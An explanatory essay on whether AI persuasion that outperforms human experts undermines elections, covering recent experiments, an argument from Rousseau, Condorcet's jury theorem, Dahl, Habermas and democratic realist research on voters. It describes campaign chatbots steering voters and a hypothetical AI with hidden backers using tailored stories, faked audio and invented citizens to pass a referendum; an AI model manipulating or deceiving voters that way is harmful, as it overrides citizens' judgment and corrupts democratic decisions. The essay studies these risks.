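# Superhuman persuasion and whether elections can still express the popular will

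## What superhuman persuasion is, and why it troubles democratic theory

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change people's minds more than skilled humans can under the same conditions. Researchers reported in 2026 that AI systems have this ability, at least in text conversations. In democratic theory, a common answer to why an elected government has the right to rule is that votes express the judgments of the people who cast them. If a machine can reshape those judgments in a direction its owner chooses, it becomes hard to say whose judgments an election result expresses.

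A voter who has backed the same party for years replies to a campaign text about housing a week before polling day, and a chatbot answers. For ten minutes she raises objections, and each time it responds at once with an argument and some figures. Nobody she knows could have answered her the way it did, including her brother, who follows politics closely, and the party's local volunteer, who knows housing policy well. She votes for the other side. Nobody bribed her, threatened her or miscounted her ballot. She may have learned something true, or she may have lost an argument to a system that would have won just as easily arguing the opposite position.

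The voter is invented, but the pieces of her story exist. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described US campaigns experimenting with AI texting, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had online participants discuss British policy questions with either an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes. Among people who initially opposed the position under discussion, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on which group the human came from. The study tested positions on policy, and a voter may be much more attached to a party than to a view about housing.

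The popular will and democratic legitimacy are at stake for every voter. The *popular will* is what the citizens of a state, taken together, want done. Theorists disagree about whether it exists before an election or whether the election creates it. *Democratic legitimacy* is the property that gives an elected government the right to rule, which is distinct from the power to rule.

Democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep authority, as Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, though this works as it should only where people can weigh reliable information about many positions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines *persuasion* as changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* bypasses that process by exploiting a weakness in the target's reasoning, and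 deception is the clearest example. The distinction can be hard to apply. A campaigner who tells a voter only carefully selected truths falls somewhere between the two, and in many such cases there is probably no clear line, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models. The review adds that people or AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably use both methods. Measuring a shift in opinion is therefore not enough to tell how much of it came from good reasons.

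### A short history of the worry

The modern fear that someone might manufacture the popular will is about a century old and grew out of the First World War. The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* recounts how governments and newspapers worked together to drum up support for the war, and in Britain spread inventions such as the Angels of Mons and the German "corpse factories". In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that the creation of consent was a very old art that democracy was supposed to have ended. He argued that it had instead improved, because its practitioners now relied on psychological research rather than rule of thumb. Persuasion had become "a self-conscious art and a regular organ of popular government", he wrote, and citizens who still relied on intuition for political knowledge exposed themselves to persuasion they could not verify.

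Edward Bernays, who made a career in public relations, looked at much the same facts and approved. His *Propaganda* (1928) opens by calling the "conscious and intelligent manipulation" of mass habits and opinions an important element in democratic society. Nobody has time to study every public question, he reasoned, so somebody has to narrow the choices down. He thought propaganda allowed a sincere and gifted politician to "mold and form the will of the people", and he objected that actual politicians did it badly. He cited a five-day speaking tour by a US senator and a colleague, Emily Newell Blair, who estimated that they had addressed at most 1,105 people whose votes might change, at a cost of $15.27 per person.

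Later writers expected AI to remove the need for a skilled person to spend time on a handful of voters. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) treated personal attention as the main bottleneck on persuasion at the time. A year earlier, Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) had imagined chatbots with millions of daily users, which their owners could retrain to support a government or an ideology, and software that would coach a person through a conversation line by line. Kokotajlo thought progress would probably be slow and defenses would improve too, so he did not expect the world to go mad. But he considered even a modest decline in a society's ability to reason together serious, because it would make that society worse at noticing all its other problems.

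In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, in a post reproduced in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reported widespread concern that AI-written messages would undermine voters' ability to decide for themselves. But they judged that the models of the day mainly offered cheap and fast persuasion at a roughly human level, though new models might well change that.

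New models did so within two years. When the results of Hackenburg and colleagues appeared in June 2026, Jack Clark began the headline of *Import AI 462* with "Superpersuasion" and concluded that whoever controls such systems can change society. In October Elon Musk forecast that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", using gamers' slang for being defeated by a single blow. Clark was describing a measured advantage over debaters and charity canvassers, while Musk used nearly the same word for something close to mind control.

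### Three strengths of persuasion

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish between persuasion that outperforms experts, persuasion that can decide elections, and persuasion that nobody can resist.

One can compare an AI system with a skilled human by giving both the same kind of listener, the same topic and the same medium, and measuring how far each shifts opinion. In such a test, AI systems moved agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a hundred-point scale, while elite competitive debaters moved it by about 8. That gap is large for a contest between persuaders, but it still leaves listeners plenty of room to resist. Just over half of the people who opposed the policy and talked with an AI did not come to support it.

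A *decisive persuasive advantage* is an edge so large that its holder can expect to choose the winner of an election whatever voters thought beforehand. Suppose a campaign's chatbot draws one voter in ten into a conversation, half of those voters support the other side, and the chatbot wins over one in five of that half and keeps them until polling day. One percent of the electorate has then switched, which moves the gap between two candidates by two percentage points. That is enough for a candidate who was trailing by 49.5 to 50.5 to win, but one who was trailing by 45 to 55 would have needed the chatbot to convert every opponent it reached just to draw level. Ordinary advertising or a good debate performance might also tip a close race. To choose the winner regardless of where the race stood, a campaign would need more than a persuasive chatbot. It would also need enormous reach, voters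 with very weak loyalties, or rivals who have nothing comparable.

Irresistible persuasion would work on anyone, including people who know what is coming and want to resist. Whether it is possible is disputed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, responds to an opponent who held that people and societies adapt to new tricks and push back, whereas a computer can be hacked suddenly. The post cites Lenin, Bonaparte and users who have wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence as proof that minds have exploitable weaknesses. One commenter suspected that evolution had already tuned humans so heavily for persuading one another that it would be harder for machines to surpass them at persuasion than at mathematics. The dictators are weaker evidence than the post suggests, since none of them persuaded everybody. The post's title partly concedes this, because an AI that could pick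 ambitious humans and help them to power would not need to be irresistible.

Researchers have shown only that AI can persuade better than experts, and only in text conversation. Nobody has shown a decisive advantage in an election. Tadepalli, who accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion "on paper", found no evidence of it working in the real world. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, is far more alarmed about the future but places the manipulation and social influence of present systems "well within the human range". That is consistent with the experiments only if "superhuman" means much more than beating experts in a text conversation, which is another reason to distinguish between strengths of superhuman persuasion.

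### The argument against elections

The case for thinking that a strong enough persuader would undo the authority of elections fits into four steps, two premises and two conclusions:

1. An election gives the winners a right to rule because votes carry the judgments of the people who cast them.
2. A strong enough persuader determines what those judgments are.
3. So, where such a persuader is at work, votes carry the persuader's judgment.
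4. So an election under those conditions gives the winners no right to rule.

For premise 2 to be true, the persuader needs a decisive advantage, meaning that it can sway enough voters to determine the election result. Out-arguing experts is not enough for this, but the persuader does not have to be irresistible to every voter.

The political scientist David Altman (no connection with OpenAI) gives the most vivid version in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI model with hidden backers drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations, organizes the signature collection, and then argues for the measure with a different story for every voter. It passes with 58% of the vote. Altman concludes that the people's will in such a case is "engineered", and that the result would be in doubt even if the vote itself were technically free and fair. The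 scenario makes his conclusion a little too easy to reach, because it also includes faked audio of a politician and many invented citizens, which would taint a referendum under almost any theory of democracy. The voter with the housing question is a harder case, because nobody need have lied to her.

Several replies dispute different parts of the argument. The strictest defenders of premise 1 hold that **votes must express voters' own judgment**, meaning views they reached by weighing reasons, not views that somebody instilled by exploiting flaws in their reasoning. These defenders agree that manipulation on a large enough scale would void an election, but they dispute the step from 2 to 3. If a voter weighs a chatbot's reasons and finds them good, the resulting view may still be fully her own.

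Others give up premise 1. If **the will was always manufactured**, as Lippmann and Bernays suspected in different ways, then AI cannot take away an independence that votes never had, and elections must get their authority from something else, such as letting citizens remove a government without bloodshed. A separate group drops the same premise because they think elections confer a right to rule by giving citizens equal power. For them **the real danger is unequal power**, with one party or company owning the persuader and everyone else subject to it. They would object even if the machine used only honest and excellent arguments.

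Premise 2 is a factual claim, and many researchers reject it because they think **voters are too hard to move**. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't panic yet* that audiences are hard to reach at all, and that social, economic and personal circumstances influence votes more than AI-generated content does. They see the alarm as part of a "cycle of technology panics". Someone can believe this about today's voters and still consistently think that unequal power over them would be unjust if it arose.

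Another objection to premise 2 is that **competition repairs the damage**. One unopposed persuader might determine what voters think, but rival parties will have their own systems and a motive to expose each other's tricks, so the decision returns to the voter. Kokotajlo considered a hopeful version, in which the truth prevails because every side has powerful software for making arguments, and rated it possible but not probable.

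Finally, some people accept all four steps and ask what could replace the mass election as a source of authority. They propose **moving decisions to bodies shielded from campaigns**, such as panels of citizens chosen by lot, who would hear evidence and deliberate.

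## The view that a vote must carry the voter's own judgment

In the eighteenth century, Rousseau and Condorcet defended versions of the view that votes carry voters' judgments, and treated a vote as evidence about what would be good for everybody. Twentieth-century theorists paid more attention to how citizens form their opinions and whether they had a fair chance to think them over. A persuader could cause an election to fail one of these standards while still meeting another.

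### Rousseau and the general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's version of this view is in a short chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), available from Standard Ebooks as *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*. The *general will* is whatever serves the citizens' common interest. Rousseau contrasted it with the *will of all*, the sum of what each person wants privately. If we take away from that sum the "pluses and minuses that cancel one another", he wrote, the general will remains. *The will of all*, a University of Waterloo lecture on the book, treats the general will as a fact that most people may not know, so counting votes does not automatically reveal it.

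Suppose a town votes on whether to build a bridge. Some people vote yes because they own land beside it, and others vote no because they run the ferry. If those private interests roughly cancel out, the result depends on whether the bridge would be good for the town.

The cancelling works only if the private interests are numerous and small. Rousseau therefore wanted citizens to have adequate information and "no communication one with another" while they decided. When factions form, their members vote alike, and the state has only as many real votes as it has factions. If one faction outweighs all the others, its private opinion wins and "there is no longer a general will". Rousseau wanted no factions at all or, failing that, as many as possible, all of them equal.

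On this account the general will is a fact about the common interest, so a persuader cannot corrupt it. A persuader can deceive people about that fact, which Rousseau thought happened often, and can also create a faction. A chatbot that steers a tenth of the electorate toward one candidate has turned those voters into a single association in Rousseau's sense, even if they have never met, heard different arguments and, unlike members of a party, do not know they belong to it. A bloc of that size only makes the result less general. To destroy the general will completely, the bloc would have to outweigh every other group, and a chatbot that could build one that large would have close to a decisive persuasive advantage.

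### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave a more exact reason to trust a majority. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, covers a vote between two options, one of which is correct. It rests on two assumptions:

1. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and all have the same chance of being right.
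2. Voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one of them got the answer right tells you nothing about whether another did.

If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the electorate grows.

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers three voters who are each right two times in three. The chance that all three are right is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 4/27, which adds 12/27. So the majority is right 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time, against 67% for a single voter.

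With 1,001 voters the effect is much stronger. If each is right 55% of the time, about 551 vote correctly on average. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer vote correctly. Chance alone almost never produces a shortfall that large, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

If a persuader gets 100 of these voters to vote for the wrong answer, the chance of a correct result falls to about 37%. The other 901 are each as likely to be right as before, but on average they cast only about 496 correct votes, and a majority needs 501.

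| Voters fixed on the wrong answer, out of 1,001 | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 91 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 150 | 1% |

A larger electorate offers no protection if the persuader captures the same share of it. With a million voters and a tenth of them fixed, the majority will be wrong practically every time, because chance can no longer tip the result the right way.

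Condorcet's successors usually model this kind of influence with an *opinion leader*, an outsider to the electorate. Each voter copies the leader's view with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) gives a limit on that probability, below which the majority of a very large electorate stays reliable even if the leader is always wrong. The limit is *d*/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the margin by which voters judging alone favor the correct option. When those voters split 55 to 45, *d* is 0.10 and the limit is about 9%. When they split 70 to 30, it is about 29%. A persuader therefore needs fewer followers on questions that voters find hard.

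Above the limit, the result depends on the leader. Suppose voters copy the leader 10% of the time and are otherwise right 55% of the time. The correct option gets 59.5% of the vote when the leader is right and 49.5% when the leader is wrong, so a huge electorate is right exactly as often as the leader is. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, warn that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader, but on a question this close, copying a tenth of the votes is enough. The copying would also be hard to notice. In Karge's simplest case, where the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability, so 9% copying produces a correlation below 0.01.

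A persuader can also undermine the first assumption without recruiting any followers. If misleading evidence reaches everybody and lowers each voter's chance of being right from 55% to 45%, a majority of 1,001 voters will be wrong about 99.9% of the time, even though each voter still judges alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why the more realistic jury theorems do not conclude that a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. The evidence that voters share limits how accurate even an enormous electorate can be.

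Condorcet's theorem concerns the accuracy of the result, so it gives no reason to object to a persuader that is right. If the chatbot makes 100 voters certain to choose the correct answer, the majority becomes more reliable, whether the chatbot reasoned with those voters or tricked them. Persuasion undermines the theorem's case for majority voting only if it makes voters err more often or leads them to make the same errors.

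The theorem also applies only where an answer can be correct. Voters in a presidential election might be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the encyclopedia notes that these questions can have different answers. Some philosophers doubt that political choices have correct answers at all. Estlund himself later called the theorem "too shaky a basis" for democratic authority, because he doubted that voters are reliably better than chance. The 99.9% figure therefore doesn't estimate how well real elections perform. The example is more useful for showing how small a captured minority can be and still undo a majority's slim advantage.

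### Following a source without surrendering judgment

Voters do share influences. The philosopher John Rawls thought this was enough to set the theorem aside, since public discussion shapes everyone's views and so votes cannot be independent. Estlund replied that Rawls had the wrong kind of independence in mind. The theorem requires that one voter being right does not make another more likely to be right, and two people can meet that condition even if they read the same newspaper.

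Estlund's rule, for sources and voters that do at least as well as chance, is that following a source does not by itself break independence if voters are right at least as often as they follow it. Suppose a voter follows her newspaper's editorials on 70 of 100 questions, and the newspaper is right on 70 of the 100. If she chooses when to follow it no better than at random, she will accept 49 of its correct positions and reject 9 of its 30 mistakes, so she will be right 58 times. Because she follows the newspaper 70 times, she would have to be right 70 times to meet Estlund's condition, which means rejecting 15 of its mistakes instead of 9.

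The reason is how often two such readers agree. If each sides with the paper 70% of the time, they will agree with each other on about 58% of questions. Two voters who shared no newspaper but were each right 70% of the time would also agree on 58%, so sharing the paper adds nothing to their agreement. But if each reader is right only 58% of the time, they would agree on about 51% if they judged independently. The extra agreement comes from the paper, so they will tend to be wrong on the same questions.

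This gives a fairly precise meaning to the idea that voters should judge their sources. A voter can rely heavily on a newspaper, a union or a chatbot, provided she is noticeably more likely to reject it when it is wrong. A superhuman persuader threatens that ability. If it can make a false position as convincing as a true one, she is equally likely to accept either, and she is back to being right 58 times. To find out whether AI persuasion breaks Condorcet's theorem, an experimenter would need to compare how often people resist a system when it argues for something false and when it argues for something true, because the average change in opinion does not show this difference.

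A very accurate source causes a different problem. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that the theorem can fail when the opinion leader is reliable, and concludes that "good leaders may be bad, while bad leaders may be good". This is probably because people have good reason to follow a reliable source, and then they share its mistakes. Suppose 1,001 voters, who are each right 55% of the time when judging independently, all adopt the view of a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. Each voter is now far more likely to be right, but the majority is wrong one time in twenty instead of about one time in a thousand.

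Consulting several chatbots may not help much, because their errors tend to be similar. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the figure for current systems may differ. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. However, those forecasters are unusually skilled, and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

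*Odds Law* (2026) calculates that with even a modest correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote share of a thousand voters varies as much as that of about ten independent voters. Eleven independent voters who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority only 63% of the time.

A person asking several AI advisers for advice cannot easily tell whether they share the same errors. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will be right about 93% of the time when they all agree, according to a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). Shared errors can make agreement much weaker evidence, but the answers on the screen look the same either way.

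### Dahl and enlightened understanding

Condorcet needed voters to be right more often than not, but the American political scientist Robert Dahl required only that they have a proper chance to work out what they want. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he made *enlightened understanding* one of his criteria for a democratic process. Citizens should have adequate and equal opportunities, within the time available before a decision, to discover and test which choice would best serve their interests. An election can meet this criterion even if some citizens don't use those opportunities.

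In her essay *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge uses a related standard. She defines people's interests as their "enlightened preferences", meaning what they would prefer if they had access to all information, including information about the other people involved.

A persuader would violate Dahl's criterion only if it took away voters' opportunity to find out and test, no matter how many votes it changed. It could do this by spreading claims two days before the poll, too late for anyone to check them, or by becoming the source people use to check claims. The voter in the housing example could still look up the chatbot's figures afterwards. But if the assistant she used took its instructions from the same campaign, she would have lost that opportunity, even though she had done everything a conscientious citizen could.

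By the same criterion, an AI system might make an election more democratic. Summerfield and colleagues think language models could do a lot to give voters accurate, balanced information and to automate fact-checking. A voter who changes her mind after getting better information from such a system has moved closer to enlightened understanding.

Mansbridge's standard is riskier if someone other than the voter applies it. Nobody can observe what a voter would want if she knew everything, but a company could claim to have calculated it. The company could then defend steering people toward their own "enlightened" choices, and could reasonably question the need for a vote. Dahl's wording leaves less room for this because it requires that citizens themselves have the opportunity to discover the answer.

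### Public reasoning in Habermas and Cohen

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American philosopher Joshua Cohen tie legitimacy to discussion between citizens. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas held that laws are legitimate only if the people they affect could agree to them in a rational discussion where only the better argument has force. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Cohen described an association whose members justify its terms through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens" (quoted in Peter, *Deliberative Democracy*). He did not expect everyone to agree, and held that when members still disagree, they vote, and the vote has authority partly because of the discussion before it.

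Neither of them could object to a persuader merely for changing people's minds. In *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, Landwehr contrasts theories that treat citizens' preferences as fixed for the purposes of a decision with deliberative theories, which explain how preferences form and change. Deliberation is supposed to change some people's minds.

The objection has to be that the persuader's side of the exchange is not public reasoning. Opponents and journalists can answer a bad argument that a candidate makes on television, but they can't answer one that a chatbot makes to a single voter in private, because they don't know about it. A million such conversations could decide an election without anyone ever having answered the winning arguments.

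Reasoning among equals also requires that each side could, in principle, persuade the other. Habermas distinguished between speaking to reach an understanding and speaking to produce an effect on the listener. A chatbot instructed to win votes for a party does the second, because it will go on supporting that party however good the voter's objections are. Many human canvassers are almost as hard to persuade, but a volunteer who hears the same complaint on forty doorsteps may begin to share it, and may tell the candidate.

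For Habermas and Cohen, persuasion makes a decision illegitimate by replacing the exchange of reasons, even if the result is a sensible policy that everyone supports. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that AI systems should improve how citizens reason but leave the conclusions to them. It also argues that a consensus produced by persuasion lacks the civic learning that helps make agreement binding. Improving people's reasoning without steering their conclusions is harder than it looks, because anyone who helps people reason better about tariffs can often predict which way their views will move, and can choose the topic to produce that shift.

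### The objection that nobody judges alone

People get their politics from parents, friends, churches, unions, employers and the news. If a voter's own judgment had to be free of influence, no election in history would have produced a legitimate government. Rousseau comes closest to demanding such independence, since in his ideal state "each citizen should think only his own thoughts".

Isolating voters would probably also worsen their judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot can stop votes from influencing each other, but voters still share evidence, a language and habits of thought, which make their opinions correlated. Discussion adds to the correlation by spreading the same information, but it also tends to improve judgment. In one of the entry's illustrations, discussion raises each person's chance of being right from 40% to 80%. A large electorate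 of independent voters who are each right 40% of the time would almost always choose wrongly, so in this case the gain in accuracy far outweighs the loss of independence.

Defenders of the view reply that whether a vote carries the voter's own judgment depends on the conditions under which the voter was influenced. Rousseau partly accepts this, because his second-best remedy is to allow factions and only try to keep them numerous and equal. Estlund accepts it completely, and the test under his rule is whether voters can tell when their sources are wrong.

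The most probing version of the reply is Cohen's example of the Stoic slaves, which *Shaping theory to adapt to reality* reproduces. These slaves know they cannot escape, so they train themselves to want to be good slaves in order to avoid frustration. They have thought about their desires more carefully than most free people do, and they act on those desires. Cohen nevertheless denied that they act autonomously, because their circumstances offered no alternatives and gave them nothing on which to use their powers of reflection. Careful thought is therefore not enough to make a view one's own.

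For voters, the example suggests looking at the conditions in which the persuasion happens. A woman whose brother talks her into switching parties can argue back, ask a friend, hear from the party she is leaving and change her mind again. If she can do the same after talking to a chatbot, then on Cohen's reasoning the chatbot's skill does not by itself disqualify her vote. Her position would be closer to the slaves' if one system, or several with the same owner, supplied the argument, the news she checked it against and the replies her friends repeated.

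The reply shows that influence alone does not invalidate an ordinary election, but defenders must still say how much influence would. Cohen acknowledged, in a passage quoted in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), that in his model and in Habermas's "inequalities in power are stipulated away". No real election meets that ideal, so falling short of it cannot by itself make an election void. Condorcet's theorem gives a threshold, about 9% in the example, but only for questions that have a correct answer and only if one knows how well voters would have judged alone.

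Defenders could say that authority comes in degrees too, and that a government elected by heavily manipulated voters has a weaker claim to obedience. That is plausible in theory but hard to apply, because a court or an electoral commission has to decide yes or no on whether the winner takes office. The reply also depends on voters having had judgments of their own for a persuader to override, which Lippmann doubted a century ago.

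## The view that the popular will was always manufactured

Lippmann's doubt was about what voters could know and had little to do with their intelligence. *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads* (Lippmann, 1922) describes an ocean island where a few Englishmen, Frenchmen and Germans lived in 1914. No cable reached it, and the British mail steamer came once every sixty days. When the steamer arrived in mid-September, the islanders were hoping for news of a French murder trial. They learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks, during which they had gone on living as neighbors.

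Lippmann thought that on most public questions, such as a tariff or a foreign war, nobody sees the whole situation. Voters respond to a picture pieced together from other people's reports, so whoever supplies the reports strongly influences the response. He thought more schooling would not help much, because the problem is a lack of time and access. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he reduced the public's job to backing the people in office when things go well and their opponents when things go badly.

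Political scientists call the writers who developed this view democratic realists. The strongest version of their argument is that there was never an independent popular will to corrupt.

### Schumpeter on where the popular will comes from

The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter built a theory of democracy on the same doubt in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). In the chapter *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, he argued against the belief that the people hold definite, rational opinions on each issue and elect representatives to carry them out. He denied that there is one common good that everyone could be persuaded to agree on, since people differ about what life and society should be. He also denied that most citizens have a definite will about national affairs.

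Schumpeter argued that people think well about matters where they feel the consequences of their mistakes. A shopper who buys bad shoes finds out, and a manufacturer who misjudges the market goes out of business. A citizen who is wrong about foreign policy suffers nothing that she can trace to her mistake, so she puts less disciplined effort into thinking about it than into a game of bridge. Schumpeter thought educated people were no better. A lawyer who examines a brief line by line doesn't apply the same tests to the political claims in his newspaper.

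This leaves an opening for politicians, business interests and idealists "with an ax to grind", who can shape and even create what the public wants. To that extent, Schumpeter wrote, "the will of the people is the product and not the motive power" of politics. He compared their methods to advertising but thought the problem was worse in politics. A pretty girl on the packet cannot sell a bad cigarette forever, because smokers try the cigarette, but voters have no similar way to try out a war.

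Schumpeter thought that people have some genuine political wants, about their town, their trade and especially their own money. In a footnote he admitted that even these come from past influences, including propaganda, and that the line between a genuine and a manufactured will is hard to draw.

### Unstable opinions and voting rules

Schumpeter relied mostly on observation and common sense, but Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, had survey data. His essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The result would be the same if 30% of people had fixed opinions and the other 70% tossed a coin each time.

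Converse tested whether people had instead been changing their minds for good reasons. If opinions drifted gradually, people's 1956 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers less well than they predicted their 1958 answers. But the 1956 answers predicted both about equally well on the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. This is consistent with a small group holding firm views and a large group answering more or less at random.

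Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that much of the instability in survey answers came from vague questions, and that the underlying opinions were considerably steadier. The objection is serious, and Achen is not an optimist about voters, since he later co-wrote the best-known realist book of recent years.

William Riker reached a realist conclusion without doubting that voters know what they want. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that the same preferences can yield different winners under different voting rules, so no result is simply the will of the people. Suppose 100 residents are deciding what to do with a piece of land:

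| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Tower | Houses | Field |
| 35 | Field | Houses | Tower |
| 25 | Houses | Field | Tower |

If each resident casts one vote and the largest group wins, the town gets a tower. If the top two options go to a runoff, the 25 who wanted houses switch to the field, which beats the tower by 60 to 40. If the town compares the options in pairs, houses beat the tower by 60 to 40 and the field by 65 to 35. If residents had other preferences, comparing pairs might produce no winner, because one majority could prefer the tower to the houses, another the houses to the field, and a third the field to the tower.

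So whoever picks the rule or the list of options can change the outcome without changing anybody's mind. Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), reexamined Riker's historical examples and argued that circular majorities are rare in practice. The three rules also agree whenever more than half the voters share a first choice. Riker's argument is strongest for close contests with several options, and it gives no reason to think that individual voters lack views a persuader could damage.

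### Voters who follow their politicians

When voters agree with their party about taxes, they may have chosen the party for its tax policy or taken their view from the party. It's hard to tell which from a single survey, so Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly. If voters choose candidates for their policies, people who already favored a policy should move toward the candidate who shares their view during the campaign. If voters instead take their views from candidates, they should keep their candidate and change their view of the policy.

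Voters mostly followed politicians on policy. In *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, Lenz (2009) reanalyzed four cases in which a campaign had seemed to make an issue weigh more heavily in people's choices. He found that campaign and media attention taught some people where the parties stood, and that these people then often adopted their own side's position. His book *Follow the Leader?* (2012) extended the work to British, Canadian and Dutch elections. "Instead of politicians following voters on policy, voters appear to follow politicians," he wrote (quoted in *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy*, a 2012 University of California, Berkeley summary of the book). Votes did respond to performance, above all to the state of the economy in the last months before the election.

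In YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, Lenz also gave an example from a single survey. Among Americans who knew the parties' positions on abortion, 74% of those who wanted it always legal approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, against 14% of those who wanted it never legal. Among the 40% who did not know the positions, the pattern disappeared. Lenz concluded that people must be adjusting at least one of these opinions to match their vote. The survey alone does not establish this, because people who follow politics closely may have joined the party whose whole outlook already suited them. The panel evidence is much less open to this explanation.

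Denmark provided an even more direct test when its Liberal Party suddenly reversed its positions on early retirement and on how long people could draw unemployment benefits (Aarhus University, *When parties change their position, voters follow*). Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard surveyed the same citizens in five waves around the reversals. They reported in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (American Journal of Political Science, 2021) that citizens' opinions changed when their party's position did. Schumpeter thought people had wants of their own on pocketbook questions such as benefits and pensions, so this result is worse for the voter than he expected.

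Politicians may be able to change voters' minds without a good argument. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) ran field experiments in which US state legislators wrote to their constituents, sometimes taking positions the recipients opposed. Recipients often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter offered little justification. According to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), those who disagreed with a letter did not think less of its sender, again regardless of how much justification it gave. If these findings hold generally, an AI system's skill at argument may matter less than whose name is on the message.

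Some opinions do hold firm. Tesler (2015), in *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions*, argued that people usually change loosely held preferences to fit their existing loyalties, but judge candidates by their firmly held attitudes when a campaign draws attention to them. Voters can therefore adopt their side's position on one issue while judging candidates by their own position on another.

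### *Democracy for Realists* and the shark attacks

Achen and Larry Bartels drew this research together in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They called the belief that voters have preferences and elections turn them into policy the "folk theory". On their account, people vote mainly as members of social groups and learn the reasons from their party afterwards. "Ideas flow downward to the people," Achen said in Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016). In *Democracy for realists* (2016), an essay adapted from the book, he and Bartels cited a 1996 survey in which most Republicans believed that the federal deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, when it had shrunk by more than half. Moderately well-informed Republicans were further from the truth than the least informed, apparently because they knew enough to recognize what their side ought to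 believe.

A more modest theory holds that voters need no views on policy as long as they can punish bad government. Achen and Bartels tested it with misfortunes that no government controls. They estimated that Al Gore lost seven states in the 2000 presidential election because voters were angry about drought or excessive rain. Their most famous case was a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. They found that President Woodrow Wilson's vote share that November was about 3 percentage points lower in four beach counties than in the rest of the state, after allowing for his 1912 result and for counties with strong party machines.

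Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. They estimated that an attack reduced the vote for the president's party by an average of half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. They then reran the New Jersey analysis in 396 ways they considered defensible, and 74% of the results were not statistically significant. Achen and Bartels had also found a drop of 12.8 points by comparing towns in one county, but they had left out a beach town because they mistakenly believed it had split in two. Restoring it reduced the drop to 5.6 points, and including all four beach counties eliminated it. Fowler and Hall also compared coastal with inland counties in nearly 600 state-level results from elections with no recent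 attack, and found a statistically significant difference 27% of the time.

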